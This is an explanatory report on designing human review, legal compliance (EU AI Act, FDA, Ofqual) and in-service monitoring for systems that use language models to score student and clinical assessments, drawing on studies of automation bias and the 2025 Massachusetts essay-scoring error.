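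The form of an explanation also affects how often reviewers follow wrong advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists given step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, though part of this gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was most accurate with that prompt. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 25% to 31% of the time with little or no explanation. When GPT-4 gave a ranked list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses.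 A review screen that lists five possible student errors could have the same effect.

Citations can raise trust without adding any information. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random.

Inattention is also part of the explanation. If 5% of scores are wrong, a reviewer sees 19 correct scores for every wrong one and has little reason to stay alert. The trials with planted errors probably kept people more alert than real work would, since half of the suggestions in the Pakistani trial's error group were wrong. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI looked confident. Their effort matters most in those cases, because automatic checks also let confident errors through.

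Reviewers are usually short of time as well. Copeland (2026) calculates in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that marking 50 essays of 1,500 words, with 200 words of feedback on each, means reading or writing 85,000 words. An institution that buys a scoring system to save that time will be reluctant to spend it on checking. People also defer more when advice is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. None of the trials above varied how long reviewers had, so the size of the effect of time pressure is unknown.

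Warnings help people a little in noticing that an AI makes errors, which is easier than catching each error. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could err reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who had not.

### Comparing review designs

Suppose a model scores 1,000 responses and gets 50 seriously wrong. A reviewer who scores without seeing the model's score disagrees with 90% of the wrong scores, while one who sees it first spots half of them. A reviewer who scores first and can revise after seeing the model's score gives way to the model a third of the time, about as often as the physicians in Chanda's study did when their first answer was right. The system flags 200 responses as uncertain, including 30 of the 50 errors. All figures except Chanda's are invented, and the table assumes that the third rater is always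 right.

| Design | Responses a person reads | Wrong scores corrected | Wrong scores left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the model's score first | 1,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Reviewer scores first, then may revise | 1,000 | 30 | 20 |
| Blind double scoring, third rater for large gaps | 1,000, and some twice | 45 | 5 |
| Blind review of flagged responses only | 200 | 27 | 23 |
| Blind audit of 60 random responses | 60 | about 3 | about 47 |

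**Scoring first.** Reviewers who score before seeing the model's output have to form their own judgement, but they can still drop it afterwards. A randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no clear advantage to either order. In the trial, 70 American clinicians diagnosed written cases. Those who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, seeing the analysis first was better by about 9 points.

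The apparent conflict with the dermatology experiment arises because the model alone scored 87% there, so deferring to it usually gave the right answer. Average accuracy is the right measure for a diagnostic assistant, but a reviewer has to catch the cases in which the model is wrong, and for that her independence from the model matters more than average accuracy.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) found no evidence that reviewers cling to a score once they have committed to it. Reviewers who first scored an apparently weaker version of a paper and then revised their scores gave final scores similar to those of reviewers who had seen only the better version.

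In **blind double scoring**, the human and the model score separately, and a third rater settles any large gap without seeing either score. The model must not see the human's answer before giving its own. When Everett's clinicians went first and pasted in their answers, the model's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) also concludes that showing a model an earlier score compromises its independence. The third rater shouldn't know which score came from the machine, given how the label affected the Greek teachers. This design catches the most errors, but it saves human marking only if the model replaces a second human marker.

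Reviewing only the cases that the system flags as uncertain takes a fifth of the work in the example, but it cannot correct the 20 errors that the model made confidently.

**Random audits.** An audit is the only way to find those confident errors with little work, so it has to include responses that the model scored with high confidence. If 5% of scores are wrong, a random sample of 60 contains 60 × 0.05 = 3 errors on average. The chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the auditor sees the model's scores and overlooks half of the errors, the chance of finding at least one drops to 78%.

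An audit estimates the error rate but doesn't correct scores outside the sample, so about 47 wrong scores remain. The estimate is also rough, because 3 errors in 60 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The builder should decide in advance how many errors will lead to a larger sample or a halt.

For practice feedback, reviewing flagged cases and auditing 60 of the rest is a reasonable compromise that requires 260 readings. Blind double scoring is easier to defend for licensing or treatment decisions. In either case, the builder can measure how well reviewers catch errors by adding a few responses with known wrong scores, without telling reviewers, and counting how many they correct.

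### When people and models do better together

Human raters are an imperfect safeguard even when they work without a model. They disagree with each other, and the professors in Madrid had overlooked details that the model found. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* argues that markers' judgement also varies with fatigue and personal leanings. In its randomised trials, AI and instructors' grades differed very little on average, but the trials did not test the effect of fatigue.

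Combining a human's mark with a model's helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each is typically off by 6 marks. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two marks is typically off by only 4.2 (6 divided by the square root of 2). If their errors correlate at 0.8, the average is off by 5.7, hardly better than one rater alone. Averaging can also make marks worse if the model is much less accurate than the human. If the human is off by 6, the model is off by 12 and their errors are unrelated, the average is off by 6.7. Seeing the model's score first makes the reviewer's errors more like the model's, which removes much of the benefit of combining the two marks.

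People assisted by a model have usually done better than people alone but not better than the model alone, as in both Everett's and Chanda's studies. Part of the reason is that people also reject good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to the predictions did not improve performance on average. They concluded that it was usually better to give a case to either a human or the AI than to an AI-assisted human. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore make them reject more good scores along with the bad ones.

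### Acceptance is not correctness

In an earlier study of 19 schoolteachers, Tian and colleagues also found that teachers valued a model's comments but distrusted its scores for final grades. Among the Greek teachers, 48% used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, but on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade. In a university course on mathematical proofs, *When LLMs Help* (2026) found that teaching assistants disagreed substantially with a model's grades but could still use its feedback on work with major errors. Copeland cites studies in South Africa and South Korea in which students also distrusted AI grading, and another in which they missed an empathetic, personal touch in the feedback.

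These opinions matter because students ignore feedback they don't trust, but the opinions are poor evidence that the feedback is right. The radiologists in Spitzer's study found the three kinds of output about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed by up to 10 points. Nearly all the clinicians in Everett's study said the model had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, yet among those who consulted it second, decisions got worse in 8% of cases. In the experiment on warnings, people who accepted more of the AI's biased advice also rated it more helpful.

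A high acceptance rate can result from careful review or from none. Suppose 95 of 100 comments are right and a teacher approves 95. She may have rejected the five wrong ones, or she may have approved all five and rejected five right ones. The builder can distinguish these cases by having experts judge the comments, then measuring the share of right comments the teacher approved and the share of wrong ones she rejected. Both figures are 100% in the first case, while in the second she approved about 95% of the right comments and rejected none of the wrong ones.

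## Legal duties and monitoring in use

Some safeguards that a careful builder would add anyway are legally required, depending on where the system runs and what its scores are used for. The European Union regulates the scoring of students directly. The United States regulates clinical software at the federal level and leaves the scoring of school tests mostly to the states. England's exam regulator does not allow a machine to be the only marker.

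### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Annex III of the Act with the latest changes. The annex lists systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes in schools, universities and vocational training, including those whose evaluations steer a student's learning. A tutoring system that scores practice essays and picks the next exercise may therefore be high-risk even if no grade depends on it.

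Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. One of the Act's examples is software that checks a teacher's finished grades for departures from the teacher's usual pattern. A system that suggests a score before the teacher has decided is much less likely to qualify, and a system that profiles individuals never qualifies. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are exempt, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A builder whose system is a borderline case would be wise to plan for the full duties.

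The Act covers systems that assess patients under a different rule. An AI medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, which they usually do for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can avoid this classification, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. A system that rates a patient's depression to guide treatment would probably be high-risk for this reason. A system that scores a nursing student's work on a mannequin counts as education because no patient is being treated.

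None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The start date for the uses in Annex III, which include education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the new dates. Manufacturers had lobbied for medical devices to be subject only to the device rules, but the final text did not do this. The question is still open because a separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the device rules the main regime, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*.

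The table gives the duties that matter most for a scoring system. Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops a system, and the deployer is whoever uses it professionally. A university that builds its own scorer and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

| Duty | Articles | What it means for a scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 14, 26 | Trained staff can understand, overrule and stop the system, and know about over-reliance |
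| Records | 12, 19, 26 | The system logs its own operation, and provider and deployer keep the logs for at least six months |
| Accuracy | 15 | Accuracy suits the purpose and stays consistent, and the instructions state how high it is |
| Monitoring | 26, 72 | The deployer watches the system in use, and suspends it and reports if it may endanger health, safety or rights |
| Notice | 26 | People learn that a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them |
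| Explanation | 86 | A person whom such a decision significantly affects can ask what part the system played |

Article 15 sets no minimum QWK or other numerical threshold, so the builder still has to justify one for the particular test. The last two duties cover the uses in Annex III, so a student can rely on them but a patient assessed by a medical device generally cannot.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems in education that infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A developer who wants to score interview candidates on empathy should therefore have the system score only what they say, and leave facial expression and tone of voice to human assessors.

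### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from that definition, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The agency issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from three weeks earlier.

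To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as a patient's record, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. The software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

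A system might read a psychiatrist's notes and recommend more intensive treatment. If it quotes the lines about sleep and suicidal thoughts and names the criteria it applied, she can check them against the record, whereas a severity score of 5 alone gives her nothing to review. It is uncertain whether the quoted lines and criteria are enough, since nobody can fully trace how a language model turned those lines into a 5. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance does not address AI specifically.

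According to the same analysis, the FDA now treats time pressure as a reason why a clinician may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation, but it has not defined which decisions are time-critical. Advice on a blocked airway would surely count, while a depression rating at a routine appointment probably would not.

According to Hooper Lundy, a health-care law firm, the FDA will also stop enforcing the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Previously, software had to offer a list of options to be exempt. That requirement may not have protected anyone, because in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, readers followed a wrong first choice far more often when GPT-4 gave a ranked list.

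The exemption covers only recommendations to professionals, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify. Software that only trains students falls outside these rules unless someone uses it on patients.

### England

Ofqual, which regulates GCSEs, A levels and many vocational qualifications in England, told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make the results unfair. The requirement for human judgement comes partly from the rules' definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* applies the ban to work that schools and colleges mark themselves as well as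 to central exams.

That is still the position. When Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, it said in a notice that its regulatory approach "remains the same". BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reprints the notice. Ofqual's letter of 18 November to exam boards covers students' misuse of AI and does not change the marking rule.

*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, extends the ban to AI as the primary marker and treats how much human involvement is enough as an open question. The safest use is quality assurance, where a person marks every script and the model picks out marks that look wrong. Some awarding bodies have set their own rules. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* lets colleges use AI assistance without asking permission, but they must tell NCFE. Their assessors must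 also review every submission in full, so colleges that follow the rule will save little marking time.

Universities set their own marking rules, but marking with AI could expose them to complaints. The ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales cannot reconsider academic judgement, which protects universities from most disputes over marks. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that this protection depends on an expert having formed a view of the work. The ombudsman can examine whether a marker did so or signed off a mark that a model suggested, because that is a question of fact. The argument is plausible but has not been properly tested. In a 2025 case, an MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the ombudsman accepted that the university could believe the marker's denial. A marker who uses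 AI will need better evidence than her own word, such as a log showing that she entered her mark before she saw the model's.

### The Massachusetts scoring error

The 2025 fault in the Massachusetts tests shows why people need a way to challenge a scoring system's results. For essays in grades 3 to 8, software gives the first score and trained people also score 10% as a check, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025). In grade 10, software and a person each score every essay once.

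The Lowell teacher reported the problem in mid-July, after the state had sent schools their preliminary results. Besides the essay that went from 0 to 6, a recheck found two others that were off by one and two points. The contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches of others. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reported that the matter was closed by early August. About 1,400 of 750,000 scores were wrong, across 145 districts. The state said this affected one or two students' scores per district, although 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district. The difference may be because many of the corrections were too small to change a student's overall result.

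Routine statistics would almost certainly have missed this fault. Even if every affected essay had lost 6 points, the state average would have fallen by only about a hundredth of a point (6 × 1,400 ÷ 750,000). A random audit of 60 essays would have had an 11% chance of including an affected essay, and a 95% chance would have required about 1,600 essays. The teacher had an advantage over any audit because she knew what her pupils could do and could compare their essays with the scores.

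But people query only the errors they notice. A pupil with an undeserved 6 has no reason to complain, and a pupil may never learn of an undeserved 0 if the teacher is too busy to look. So one successful query should prompt a search for other errors with the same cause, as it did in Massachusetts. It would also cost little to have people score every essay that gets a 0 or scores far below the pupil's other work.

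Human and conventional scoring need the same checks as scoring by language models. The Texas Tribune reported that an annual review in Texas changed test scores in 11 districts and raised the official ratings of nine schools. The state's automated scoring engine had not graded any of the responses involved.

### A monitoring routine

Monitoring starts with a fixed model version. The program should compare the version name the supplier returns with the approved one and stop scoring if they differ. Because the software around a model can change too, the system should rescore a reference set of expert-scored responses on a schedule. The set should cover the whole scale, with extra responses near the pass mark, and nobody should use it to improve the prompt.

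Suppose the reference set has 100 essays scored out of 20, and the gap between an essay's score at launch and its score today has a standard deviation of 1 point. The average gap is then uncertain by 0.1 points (1 divided by the square root of 100). If the builder checks weekly and stops the system whenever the average moves by 0.2 points or more, chance will cause a false stop about twice a year. A limit of 0.3 would cause one about every seven years and still detect a real shift of half a point 98% of the time.

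A weekly check can miss a fault that lasts an afternoon. Mixing a few reference essays into every batch of real ones helps catch such faults, if the system scores each essay in its own prompt.

Results on the reference set show changes in the scorer but not in the people it scores. The builder should therefore also track the mean and spread of new scores and the share of those scores that human reviewers change, separately for groups such as language learners. Together, these measures and the reference set results help identify the cause of a change.

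| Reference set | New responses | Human changes to scores | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Shift the same way | Rise | The model, the prompt or the correction has changed |
| Steady | Shift | Steady | The students or the task have changed |
| Steady | Steady | Rise in one group | The system handles that group's responses badly, perhaps because of the recogniser |
| Steady | Steady | Fall almost to zero | Reviewers may have stopped checking |

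Comparing groups reliably requires many scores. If reviewers change 12% of 200 language learners' scores and 6% of 800 other students' scores, the observed difference is 6 percentage points, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 11. That is enough to justify an investigation but not yet a conclusion. For the last row, the planted wrong scores will show whether reviewers are still reading.

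The builder should write down the limits before launch, name someone with authority to stop the system, and arrange for people to take over the scoring if it is stopped. Some events require action before any average changes. For example, a single harmful piece of advice about a drug dose is reason enough to withdraw that advice the same day.

Stopping a faulty system does not correct scores already released, so the log has to show which ones the fault affected. For each response, it should record the time, the exact prompt, the model version and settings, the raw and corrected scores, the evidence the system cited, and the human reviewer's decision. A builder who discovers that the software failed for three hours on a Tuesday can then find every affected student instead of having to rescore everything.

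### Notice, appeal and data protection

People can challenge a score only if they know how it was produced. A notice can be short: "An AI system and a teacher each scored your essay. The teacher decided your mark. You can ask for a new mark until 30 June." The University of Exeter's *Guidance on AI in Marking and Feedback* asks markers to be open with students about when and how they use AI. Patients should hear about any use of AI before an interview, while they can still object to being recorded.

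On appeal, a person who has seen neither earlier score should mark the original work. For a spoken exam, they should mark the recording rather than the transcript, because the speech recogniser may have caused the error. A fresh human mark means the appeal does not depend on the model's explanations, which Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) warns may be unreliable or unavailable. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's chief regulator told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker.

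EU data protection law already applies to all these uses, whatever the AI Act's timetable. In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice held that exam answers and examiners' comments are the candidate's personal data, and a model's comments very likely count too. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts the use of software alone to make decisions with serious effects, and sets stricter conditions for health data. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires a hospital to have a special contract with an AI supplier before sending it identifiable notes, and the education privacy law FERPA limits how schools share student records.

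The contract should specify where the supplier stores the data, when it deletes them and whether it may train models on them. Williamson names training on students' work as a critical concern and a factor in choosing between an outside model and one the institution runs itself. Replacing names with code numbers helps, but an essay about a parent's illness or a note about a rare disease can still identify its subject.

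Scored examples are real people's work, and the prompt includes them every time the system scores someone else, so a model that writes comments could repeat one student's words to another. Builders should get permission for the examples, or have experts rewrite them and score them again. Logs need similar care because they contain complete responses. The AI Act requires keeping logs for at least six months, and appeals may arrive later, but data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. A sensible rule is to delete the full text once the last appeal has closed and the legal minimum has passed, and to keep only anonymous totals for monitoring.
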